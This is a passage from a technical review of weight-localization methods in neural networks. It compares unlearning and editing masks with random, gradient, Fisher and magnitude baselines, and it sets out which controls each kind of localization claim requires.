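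$$\frac{J_{\text{other}}-J_0}{1-J_0}=\frac{0.397-0.333}{1-0.333}\approx 0.10$$

On CIFAR-100 the index was about 0.11. These low values suggest that the masks depend on the class being forgotten, although the paper concludes that they have little to do with it. Magnitude masks, which are identical for every class, would score 1, and masks that overlapped only by chance would score 0. A Jaccard index of 0.397 means that two masks share about 57% of their weights, compared with 50% by chance. SalUn's masks for different classes were therefore almost as different as random ones.

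The paper also relies on finding the same small overlap (0.395) between retain-set and forget-set masks, but that result is equally compatible with masks that are specific to their data. When the experimenters kept the images and randomized only the labels, the index rose to 0.674, or about 81% of weights in common, so the images have a large effect on the selection. It is still unknown whether the masks reflect the class or just the particular sample of images. Computing one mask from each half of a class's images would settle this. High overlap between the halves would mean the score reflects something stable about the class, while low overlap would mean much of the ranking is noise.

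The study's comparison of SalUn's mask with an independent random mask has a similar problem. The two masks overlapped exactly as much as chance predicts, but any fixed mask would do the same, including one that contained precisely the right weights.

The gradient and Fisher masks, by contrast, were nearly the same. They shared about 91% of their weights on CIFAR-10 (Jaccard index 0.83) and 97% on CIFAR-100 (0.94), so their equal results are unsurprising. Part of this overlap probably comes from how Habbati and colleagues estimated Fisher information. They squared the gradients of whole batches, a shortcut that moves the Fisher ranking closer to a ranking by average gradient. A Fisher score computed example by example might have selected a more distinct set of weights.

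The evidence for general importance is better in language models. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on five tasks in sequence: code, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing. They used LoRA, which adds pairs of matrices called $B$ and $A$, and trained only 10% of the entries in the $B$ matrices. One mask selected the entries with the largest average absolute gradients on 64 general instructions. When they computed the gradients on the tasks' own data instead, 58% of the selected entries stayed the same. This is far more than the 10% expected by chance, so much of the ranking did not depend on the task.

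Selecting generally important weights for training can harm a model's other abilities. Sun, Zhou and colleagues measured how much the loss on each of the first four tasks rose from just after the model learned that task to the end of the sequence. The average rise was 0.449 with the gradient mask and 0.294 with a random mask of the same size. The random mask did better with all seven seeds, and with all four seeds on a second model, Phi-2.

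The gradient mask had reached a lower loss on each task immediately after training on it, so it learned more and then forgot more. Both masks used the same learning rate, which gives a stronger update when the trained entries are those with the largest gradients. A lower rate for the gradient mask might have closed some of the gap. Even though the gradient mask learned more, the random mask had the lower final loss on the earlier tasks for six of the seven seeds. Accuracy on the two multiple-choice tasks did not clearly favour either mask. The gradient mask retained 0.9 percentage points more accuracy on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 points in favour of the random mask to 4.8 in favour of the gradient mask.

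### The number of weights in each layer

A score computed over the whole network may beat a uniform random mask only because of how many weights it keeps in each layer. Suppose a network has one layer of 1,000 weights and another of 9,000, and a score keeps 500 from each. A uniform random mask of the same total size would keep about 100 and 900. Shuffling the score's mask within each layer preserves the number kept per layer and so gives a layer-matched random control.

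Two studies from 2020 used this check on methods that prune a network before training it. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested four scores (SNIP, magnitude, GraSP and SynFlow) on image classifiers up to the size of ResNet-50. The scores generally beat uniform random pruning. But when the researchers shuffled the masks within layers before training, accuracy stayed the same or improved. Magnitude was useful only because standard initialization gives some layers larger weights than others. With every layer initialized at the same variance, magnitude did no better than random pruning.

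Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, found the same with SNIP, GraSP and "lottery tickets", which are subnetworks found by training a network, pruning its smallest weights and resetting the rest to their initial values. Accuracy also held up when they computed the masks on images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on real data. They went on to replace the scores with a formula. In a residual network with $L$ layers, layer $l$ keeps a share of its weights proportional to

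$$(L-l+1)^2+(L-l+1)$$

and the weights themselves are a random draw. In a 32-layer network, layer 16 thus keeps a share about 29% as large as layer 1's. The table compares these "random tickets" with other methods on ResNet-32 and CIFAR-10, where the full network reached 94.6%.

| Method | 90% of weights removed | 95% removed | 98% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 92.8 | 91.2 | 87.9 |
| GraSP | 92.8 | 91.8 | 89.2 |
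| Random tickets | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| Pruning after training, then retraining | 94.1 | 93.0 | 90.8 |
| The same, with surviving values shuffled within layers | 92.4 | 91.3 | 88.5 |

The last two rows show where the finding stops holding. Once a network has learned something, its individual weights matter, and shuffling their values within layers lowers accuracy even with the same mask. Frankle and colleagues likewise found that shuffling the mask hurts magnitude pruning after training, and that SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude become more sensitive to shuffling the later in training they are used.

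The weights in an untrained layer are random draws from one distribution, so little distinguishes one from another. Consistent with this, Singh and Liu (2021) observed in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* that shuffling barely changed the distribution of the weights that survived pruning. Localization methods work on trained models, so these results do not directly apply to them.

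More recent tests have found that, in some cases, it matters which weights are kept within each layer. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) learns a probability of keeping each weight. Its masks divided the kept weights among layers much as other methods did, but they consistently beat versions shuffled within layers, especially when few weights remained. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) shuffled masks in three ways: across the whole network, with the same share of weights kept in every layer, and with each layer's original share preserved. The unshuffled masks outperformed the shuffled ones.

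In pretrained language models, how a score divides deletions among layers seems to explain little of its advantage in pruning. Deleting the smallest-magnitude half of the weights in each layer of LLaMA-7B raises perplexity from 5.68 to 17.29. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OWL, a method that varies the fraction deleted from layer to layer, lowers perplexity to 16.35, which removes about 8% of the increase. Ranking weights by Wanda instead, while still deleting half of each layer, lowered it to 7.95, as described earlier, which removes about 80% of the increase.

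Other ways of dividing the budget might help more. *GroupMask* (2026) learns a separate budget for every weight matrix, and about half of the variation in its budgets is between types of matrix, such as attention and MLP matrices. A control that matches only the number of weights in each transformer block would not account for this variation, so matching the number in each matrix is safer.

In LoRA, an unequal division of mask entries between the matrices $A$ and $B$ hid a difference between masks. $B$ starts at zero, and the gradient with respect to $A$ is proportional to $B$, so every entry of $A$ starts with a gradient of exactly zero. A gradient mask computed at the start therefore contains only entries of $B$, while an ordinary random mask draws from both matrices. Sun, Zhou and colleagues compared these two masks and found almost equal forgetting, 0.437 for the gradient mask and 0.428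 for the random one. When they drew both masks from $B$, the random mask did better with all seven seeds, even though the gradient mask was still nearly twice as large. The random mask still did better when the two masks were the same size.

They also tested whether the gradient mask did worse because it concentrated its budget on certain types of matrix. Spreading the budget evenly over the matrices did not reliably help. For three of the four seeds, the result was closer to the gradient mask's than to the random mask's, though differences between sessions make this comparison less certain.

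### Many subsets are sufficient

Training has a freedom that deletion lacks, because gradient descent can still give each selected weight any value.

Suppose the desired change consists of $k$ conditions, each a required shift in one output, listed in a vector $b$. Let $J_m$ be the table of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the $n$ weights in the mask. For small changes $\Delta$, the conditions are

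$$J_m\Delta = b$$

This is a system of $k$ equations with $n$ unknowns. If $n$ is much larger than $k$, almost any choice of weights gives at least one solution, and usually infinitely many. For example, if the only condition is that an output must rise by 1, and its derivatives with respect to two weights are 1 and 2, training can meet the condition by raising the first weight by 1 or the second by 0.5. Neither weight is the unique location of the change.

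Restricting the mask does have a cost. With one condition, the smallest solution moves weight $i$ by

$$\Delta_i = \frac{b\,J_i}{\sum_{j\in m}J_j^2}$$

A random mask with a share $r$ of the weights contains about a share $r$ of the full sum, so each weight has to move about $1/r$ times as far, and the learning rate should rise by the same factor. Xu and Zhang found that the best rate did rise as the mask shrank, to as much as 0.1 when only 0.001% of the weights were trainable. They also found that longer training could make up for a low rate, and that larger models could be trained with sparser masks. Masks that select the weights with the largest gradients need smaller moves, so they learn faster at a given rate, but that isn't evidence that they can reach solutions a random mask can't.

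By a rough count, typical unlearning experiments are far from the limit. TOFU has 4,000 questions, so if the answers average 50 tokens, setting the probability of every answer token imposes about 200,000 conditions. Lee and colleagues trained 10% of the value vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, or about 188 million weights, more than 900 per condition. Qian and colleagues' experiments used 6 million weights, about 30 per condition. The true number of constraints is probably much smaller than 200,000, because the conditions overlap and forgetting only requires making an answer improbable.

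By this count, random masks on TOFU should start to fail at or below about 200,000 weights, a thousandth of the number Lee and colleagues used. For a few facts and a small retain set, the limit might be hundreds or thousands of weights. These figures are rough, because the linear approximation gets less accurate as the weights change more.

Experiments confirm that such a limit exists. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, trained image classifiers while letting the weights move only along $d$ random directions. Unlike a mask, each direction mixed all the weights, but both methods limit the number of adjustable quantities. The chance of reaching a given accuracy jumped from near 0 to near 1 as $d$ passed a threshold, which was a small fraction of the number of weights.

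In three dimensions, a random line will almost always meet a plane but miss another line. In general, if the solutions fill all but $k$ of the dimensions, the search needs at least $k$ directions to meet them. Larsen and colleagues extended this to curved sets of solutions, whose effective dimension depends on how large they appear from the starting point. The search needed more directions for more demanding targets and fewer when the networks had already trained for a few steps, since the solutions were then closer. A pretrained language model similarly starts close to solutions for most fine-tuning tasks.

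*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) reports that linear networks with one, two and three hidden layers all reached near-zero loss with 20 or 21 trainable dimensions, on a problem that in theory requires at least 20. The number of dimensions these networks needed therefore depended on the task rather than on the size of the network.

Well above the threshold, importance should have little effect on which weights can learn a task. In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of rows or columns, called a slice, and compared ways of choosing it. Accuracy was nearly identical whether they chose slices with the highest, lowest or mixed Wanda scores, or made no selection. Moving a slice within the matrix changed accuracy by at most about 1%.

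Under their theory, a slice is wide enough when it has at least as many rows or columns as there are main directions of variation in the model's features for the task. For unfamiliar tasks or heavily pruned models, the features vary in more directions, so the slices must be wider. The theorem for a single slice guarantees only that training it lowers the loss somewhat. Matching full fine-tuning requires slices in many layers. The method also moves the slices to new positions during training, so the final update covers more weights than are trainable at any one time.

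Random masks also work in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a random 1% or less of a language model's weights matched training all of them across several models and tasks.

Without training, the argument from many subsets no longer applies, and chosen weights regain their advantage over random ones. *DV-Lens* (2026) intervened on selected columns of language models' weight matrices and succeeded in 30.8% of cases on average, compared with 3.1% for random columns of the same matrices, although the random figure comes from one draw per setting. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that ablating random attention heads, matched to the identified circuit's head count in each layer, usually left performance near its normal level. In Pythia 1B, however, one random set had a large effect that depended mostly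 on which heads were drawn.

A random mask can succeed because many solutions exist, but those solutions may not be equally good. Two masks may both let the model forget but differ in how much they damage other abilities or how easily the facts return, so each comparison has to measure these differences. On LACUNA, random value vectors came ninth and last of ten selections, even though training them produced some forgetting.

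### Telling the explanations apart

Comparing five masks with the same budget can distinguish the explanations. The first mask comes from the localization method, and the second comes from the same method applied to a different target, such as another class or an unrelated set of facts. The third is a random mask matched to the first in every layer and matrix. The fourth is a uniform random mask, and the fifth is a random mask confined to layers that the localization method mostly leaves out. The table shows the pattern of results to expect if each explanation is the main one.

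| Explanation | Method's mask | Mask for another target | Matched random | Uniform random | Random in other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient's distribution over layers decides | Good | Good | Good | Good | Poor |
| The score measures general importance | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Only the number of weights per layer matters | Good | Good if its layer counts are similar | Good | Poor | Poor |
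| Many subsets are sufficient | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| The method found weights specific to the target | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The results of Habbati and colleagues fit different rows of the table depending on the measure. Judged by the model's answers, training in other layers worked about as well, which fits the row for many sufficient subsets. For prototype recovery on CIFAR-100, the early-layer mask differed from the others, as in the first row. A team should therefore fill in the table separately for forgetting, retention and recovery.

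Each mask needs its own learning-rate search, and a method that tends to select large weights also needs a magnitude-matched random control like the one in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. One random draw is usually enough when the control has little effect, according to *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, but at least five are needed when the effect is large or unexpected.

The budget matters most. At 10% of a large model, all five masks may do well because each contains far more weights than the task requires. The team could test this by repeating the comparison at smaller budgets until the uniform random mask fails, then doubling the number of facts and finding the budget at which it fails again. If many subsets are sufficient, that failure point should rise with the number of facts. At a budget just below that point, a method that has found the right weights should still succeed.

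## Which claims require beating the cheap scores

A tie with a cheap score refutes some claims about localization and leaves others standing. Suppose a study selects 1% of a language model's weights and reports that they hold the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Readers could take this to mean any of four things:

- Usefulness: training only these weights changes the answer more effectively, or with less damage, than training others.
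- Specificity: the model uses these weights for this fact and not for others.
- Causal necessity or sufficiency: removing these weights destroys the answer, or keeping only them preserves it.
- Explanation: these weights produce the answer in a particular way, for example by adding the city to the model's internal representation of the tower.

### The comparison each claim needs

A claim that a localization is useful has to be tested against other selections of weights. *CLUE* (2025), which presents a circuit-based unlearning method, reports that localization-based methods preserved a model's other abilities significantly better than methods that fine-tune without localization, such as NPO. That comparison cannot separate the effect of choosing particular weights from the effect of training fewer of them. The later study by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, added a random selection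 of the same size as the circuit. When they made a model forget biology questions, the random selection produced about three fifths of the circuit's gain in forgetting over full training. To learn whether the interpretability work was worth the effort, a team also needs controls selected by weight magnitude, gradient saliency and Fisher information.

A selection that is specific to a fact should stay the same when the question is reworded and change when the fact changes. Causal tracing has had trouble with both. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed "Paris" at layer 16 for one sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and at layers 12 and 20 for two rephrasings. For the Space Needle, rewording moved "Seattle" from layer 18 to layer 14.

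Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe the opposite problem in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. They traced three facts about the Japanese pop group SMAP: the country where it formed, the language of that country, and the kind of group it was. Tracing pointed to much the same layers each time, although the last fact has nothing to do with the other two. They suggest that tracing finds the region related to the entity instead of the whole fact. To measure this more generally, they used a relative similarity score:

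$$\mathrm{RSim}=\max\left(\frac{\mathrm{Sim}_{\text{cand}}-\mathrm{Sim}_{\text{all}}}{1-\mathrm{Sim}_{\text{all}}},\,0\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Sim}_{\text{cand}}$ is the overlap between the layers selected for prompts that ought to match, and $\mathrm{Sim}_{\text{all}}$ is the overlap for prompts in general. If the overlaps are 0.8 and 0.7, the score is only 0.33, because most of the overlap also occurs between prompts in general. For causal tracing, the score stayed below 0.6 when more than five layers were selected. There is no agreed threshold for a good score, so the most informative comparison would be a Fisher ratio computed on the same prompts. Magnitude selects the same layers for every prompt, whatever the fact, so both overlaps would be 1 and the relative score would be undefined.

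A causal claim needs an ablation and a random control that matches the selection in size, layers and, ideally, weight magnitudes, because deleting any 1% of the weights might damage the answer. The selection does not also have to beat a baseline score. For example, one MLP block might add the city to the model's representation and a later attention head might read it from there. Ablating either one destroys the answer, so both are necessary, and a gradient score that ranks the head first is no evidence against the block. In another model, two heads might each carry the city to the output. Keeping either head is enough to produce the answer, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. In both examples, if the part chosen by a baseline score does as well on the test as the selected part, that refutes only the claim that the selected part is the only one.

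An explanation assigns roles to a model's parts. Researchers test it against rival explanations by working out what each one implies for untried inputs or interventions, then trying them.

### Localization and editing success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that a causal claim can fail to support a usefulness claim in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer language model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. They measured where causal tracing placed each fact, then checked whether the fact was easier to change there.

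For the tracing, they corrupted each sentence by adding random noise to its subject, then restored the clean MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers and measured the patching effect on the answer's probability. For the editing, they used ROME, a method that makes a small, structured change to the second MLP matrix of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME's designers had picked an early-to-middle layer because tracing effects were largest there on average. Hase and colleagues edited every fact separately at nine different layers and scored each edit by

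$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means the edit raised that probability as far as possible.

Tracing was a poor guide to editing. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and how easily it could be edited was slightly negative, at −0.13, and it was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, yet the edits still worked.

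Those percentages partly reflect ROME's high scores, which averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last and so left little variation for tracing to explain. The large share explained by the layer probably comes mostly from failures at the last layer. But the finding also held in experiments where scores had more room to vary. Hase and colleagues tested three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The results were similar on a second dataset, on GPT2-XL, and with a localization method that zeroes representations.

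Causal tracing helped most with a goal called fact forcing, which trains the model to give the correct answer even when the subject is noisy, using the same noisy input as tracing. Even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. That fixed rule is the low-compute baseline in this study, which did not include gradient or Fisher scores.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where information appears as the model runs, which is a different question from where an edit will change the output. An edit at one layer may override information that accumulates at others. They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so the layer at which information enters ought to matter. They still see value in tracing, which helped to reveal the role of MLP blocks at the last token of the subject. ROME does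 work better on average when it edits there than at other tokens.

More recent results seem to conflict. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of from left to right. They moved a four-layer editing window through each model and compared average editing success with average tracing effects. The rank correlation was 0.98 for LLaDA and 0.33 for Dream, where editing worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested.

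The correlation of 0.98 is compatible with the earlier study, which compared different facts at the same layer, because Park and Jo compared different layers after averaging over facts. Suppose layer 5 is the best place to edit every fact, but tracing peaks at layer 3 for half of them and at layer 7 for the rest. The average tracing curve can still peak at layer 5, even though tracing picks the wrong layer for every fact. The windows also overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than windows. Park and Jo chose their own editing layers by measuring editing success directly.

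### The case for a strict requirement

When a localization claim is about a practical result, the argument for requiring it to beat magnitude, gradient and Fisher scores is straightforward. If a mask of the weights with the highest $|w\cdot g|$ values gives the same forgetting, retention and resistance to recovery, the team could have skipped the interpretability work.

Another argument is that people can fit a story to almost any set of components that works. Wang and Veitch (2025) give an example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, where they repeated an earlier experiment on making a language model more truthful. Simple classifiers identified the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Shifting the outputs of those heads in the direction that separated true from false worked far better than doing the same at 16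 random heads ($p \approx 10^{-8}$).

The shift was only a rough guess at a good edit, so Wang and Veitch next trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Edits at the 16 selected heads then worked about as well as an edit trained across all the heads, but so did many edits at random heads, including ones that had failed before. When they tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five did as well as the edit across all the heads. None of the five had stood out in the classifier results. If that proportion holds for the whole model, roughly 200 heads would each work alone, although a sample of 24 is compatible with anything from about 95 to 415. A researcher who happened to test one of them could easily have reported it as the model's truthfulness head.

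Successful edits at the selected heads are evidence for that location only if successful edits elsewhere would count against it. A defender of localization could drop the original argument from editing and say that the classifiers were meant to find where the model represents truth, so a trained edit elsewhere doesn't show they were wrong. The selected heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch accept that these heads might be special in this narrower sense, though they do not consider the evidence rigorous.

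### The case against

The best argument against the requirement comes from the experiments with planted facts. Lee and colleagues found that training the region that contained the facts had no detectable advantage over training a random region. A rule that rejects the correct location whenever it ties with another cannot be a general test for correct locations. In unlearning and editing, a tie may only mean that training can produce the same output in many ways.

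Importance scores also don't describe the algorithm a model uses. Suppose that, in the Greater-Than example of a war that began in 1517, one researcher thinks certain heads copy the starting year and later MLP blocks favour every larger number. Another thinks the MLP blocks have memorized common pairs of years. Both accounts may involve the same components, so no ranking of components can decide between them.

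An intervention could test the first researcher's explanation. The researcher would predict that replacing the heads' outputs with those from a sentence about 1562 makes the years from 18 to 62 less likely and leaves later years likely, even for pairs of years that rarely occur in text. A gradient score can suggest that the heads matter, but it can't provide this prediction. So the explanation could pass a demanding test even if the gradient score selects an equally faithful circuit.

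Someone who favours the strict requirement can reply that such predictions also need controls, because a vague account may be compatible with any result, and researchers may make many predictions and report only the ones that came true. If the prediction is only that certain components will matter on new inputs, researchers can make a competing prediction by recomputing a gradient score on those inputs, so the comparison with a baseline score is still needed. The researcher therefore has to state the prediction in advance, and it has to concern something a ranking does not determine, such as an intermediate value or the kind of error the model will make.

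A study should therefore have to beat the baseline scores if it claims that its localization is useful, or if it offers successful editing or unlearning as evidence. This requirement is too strict for causal claims and is the wrong test for explanations, which need to make predictions that rival accounts don't share. The study by Guo and colleagues came close to meeting this standard for explanations, because its distinction between looking up a fact and extracting it implied which edits should survive a change of question format.

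### A theorem about attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on what some importance scores can reveal about a model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* concerns methods that give each input feature $j$ a number $\phi_j$, computed for an input $x$ relative to a baseline, such as an image with every pixel set to black. The main theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the numbers always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

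$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly, and has only the attribution to go on. Let specificity and sensitivity be the probabilities of a correct answer in the two cases, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

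$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin toss achieves a sum of exactly 1, so the user cannot be sure of doing better than guessing. The same bound holds for any other pair of behaviours near $x$. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range in question and that the class of models is rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

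Two models each take one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first computes $f(x)=x$. The second rises from 0 to 1.5 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 as $x$ reaches 1. Both outputs grow by 1 between the baseline and the input, so any complete method assigns the feature a value of 1 in both models. The plain gradient at the input differs, since it is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second.

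Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, over a small enough range, the gradient can always distinguish a nearly flat model from one that is clearly not flat. Their impossibility theorem does not apply to the gradient or to most of the cheap scores, because they are not complete.

| Score | Does the theorem cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients or SHAP on input features | Yes | Complete and linear |
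| Integrated gradients on one layer's activations | Yes, if the rest of the network meets the assumptions | The activations take the place of input features |
| Gradient size | No | Does not add up to the change in output |
| $\lvert w\cdot g\rvert$ and attribution patching | No | First-order estimates, which add up to the change only in special cases |
| Magnitude, Wanda and Fisher scores | No | Not designed to divide up a change in output |
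| Ablating one part at a time | No | Separate effects leave out interactions |
| Learned masks | No | Trained directly on the task |

Arora and colleagues explain why their learned ranking is exempt. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scores need not sum to any particular total. Their method also directly optimizes the researcher's chosen objective, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

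Scores that the theorem doesn't cover can still fail. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could identify which features affected the output and in which direction. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to chance.

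The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the attributions alone. It doesn't imply that masks based on integrated gradients will lose to random ones, and one method that uses integrated gradients, EAP-IG-inputs, was the strongest baseline in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. A researcher who can also run the model can learn more. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. For a mask, the equivalent is to ablate or train the selected weights and measure the result.

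### When a win is not enough

A localization method can beat its control without having found anything about the target if the control is a poor choice of layers. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing the last three layers of Gemma 3 with editing layers chosen by causal tracing. Tracing raised a measure of fine-grained generalization from 70.9 to 75.0, but a matching measure of unwanted side effects got worse, falling from 19.8 to 17.4. The three broader measures rose by less than half a point. The paper argues that edits to the final layers can capture only superficial associations. Tracing's advantage may therefore show only that the last layers are a bad place to edit, and a fixed block of middle layers might have done as well.

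A stricter comparison would try every block of the same size, as Park and Jo did. *Moir* (2026), a recent editing method, instead justifies its choice of layers by tracing, taking the six neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. In Qwen3 8B, the traced effect peaked at layer 8 before instruction tuning and at layer 14 afterwards. A sweep over both versions would show whether the best place to edit also moved.

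The intervention can also favour one set of components. In the truthfulness experiment, the same activations determined which heads to edit and how to edit them. Wang and Veitch suggest that heads with low classifier accuracy may have received noisy, ineffective edits. This would explain why random heads looked much worse until every set had its own trained edit. Equal tuning therefore has to cover the form of the intervention as well as the learning rate.

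The choice of contrast can have a similar effect. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline that set every feature to zero than with one that set each feature to its minimum. A method that compares clean prompts with noisy ones may beat a gradient score computed on clean prompts alone because its contrast is better. Computing the gradient score from the same pairs of prompts would test this.

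### Whether a gradient score can be a mechanistic finding

The distinction between baseline scores and interpretability methods depends partly on what people use them for. As the section on circuits showed, SNIP is attribution patching applied to single weights, and the same formula can be used to compress a network or to study it.

Park and Jo used such a score to check their causal tracing results. They multiplied each MLP block's output by its gradient, and the pattern across layers had a rank correlation with the tracing results of 0.90 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. They also replaced the MLP outputs with zeros in one group of layers after another, and the resulting damage to the answer correlated with the tracing results at 0.95 and 0.98. Without this second test, the agreement between the gradient score and tracing would be the circular evidence that Boglioni and colleagues warn against.

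In this case, a tie with a gradient score supports the localization claim, because both methods pick the same layers and an intervention confirms them. When two methods tie but select different components, the result suggests redundancy or a poor test. Studies that report a tie should also report how much the selections overlap.

A gradient score that passes such a test shows that the answer causally depends on certain parts of the model. This is a useful starting point for finding a mechanism, but it does not show what those parts compute. The same limit applies to much stronger methods. Arora and colleagues used their learned ranking to find which weight changes make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse requests. Returning 1% of the model's weights to their values before instruction tuning removed the refusals while preserving its other capabilities. This causal result does not explain how the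 model recognizes a request it should refuse. To explain that, someone would have to propose what the changed weights detect and predict how the model will respond to requests it has not seen.

### Claims and controls

The table assumes equal budgets and tuning for every selection. A tie means a result that rules out any difference large enough to matter.

| Claim | Minimum controls | What a win shows | What a tie shows |
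|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness: training here works better | Random and layer-matched masks, gradient saliency, a Fisher ratio, and training all weights | The selection has practical value for this objective and budget | The localization step added nothing to the practical result, but the location may still be correct |
| Specificity: these weights serve this fact and not others | The same method on paraphrases and other facts, magnitude, and a Fisher ratio with the same contrast | The selection follows the fact more closely than the controls do | Against other facts' masks, the selection may reflect the entity or general importance; against a Fisher ratio, the cheap score is equally specific |
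| Necessity: removing these parts destroys the behaviour | Random sets matched for size, layer and magnitude, plus tests on unrelated tasks | The behaviour depends on these parts under this type of ablation | Against random sets, the damage may be general; against a cheap score, other parts may be necessary too |
| Sufficiency: keeping only these parts preserves the behaviour | Matched random sets, attribution patching, and a second type of ablation | These parts can support the behaviour without the rest | Against random sets, the test is too easy; against a cheap score, several circuits may be sufficient |
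| Explanation: these parts compute the answer in this way | A rival explanation, predictions fixed in advance, new inputs, and interventions on intermediate values | The account predicted something its rivals did not | The test cannot decide between the accounts; a tie with a cheap score on faithfulness leaves the question open |
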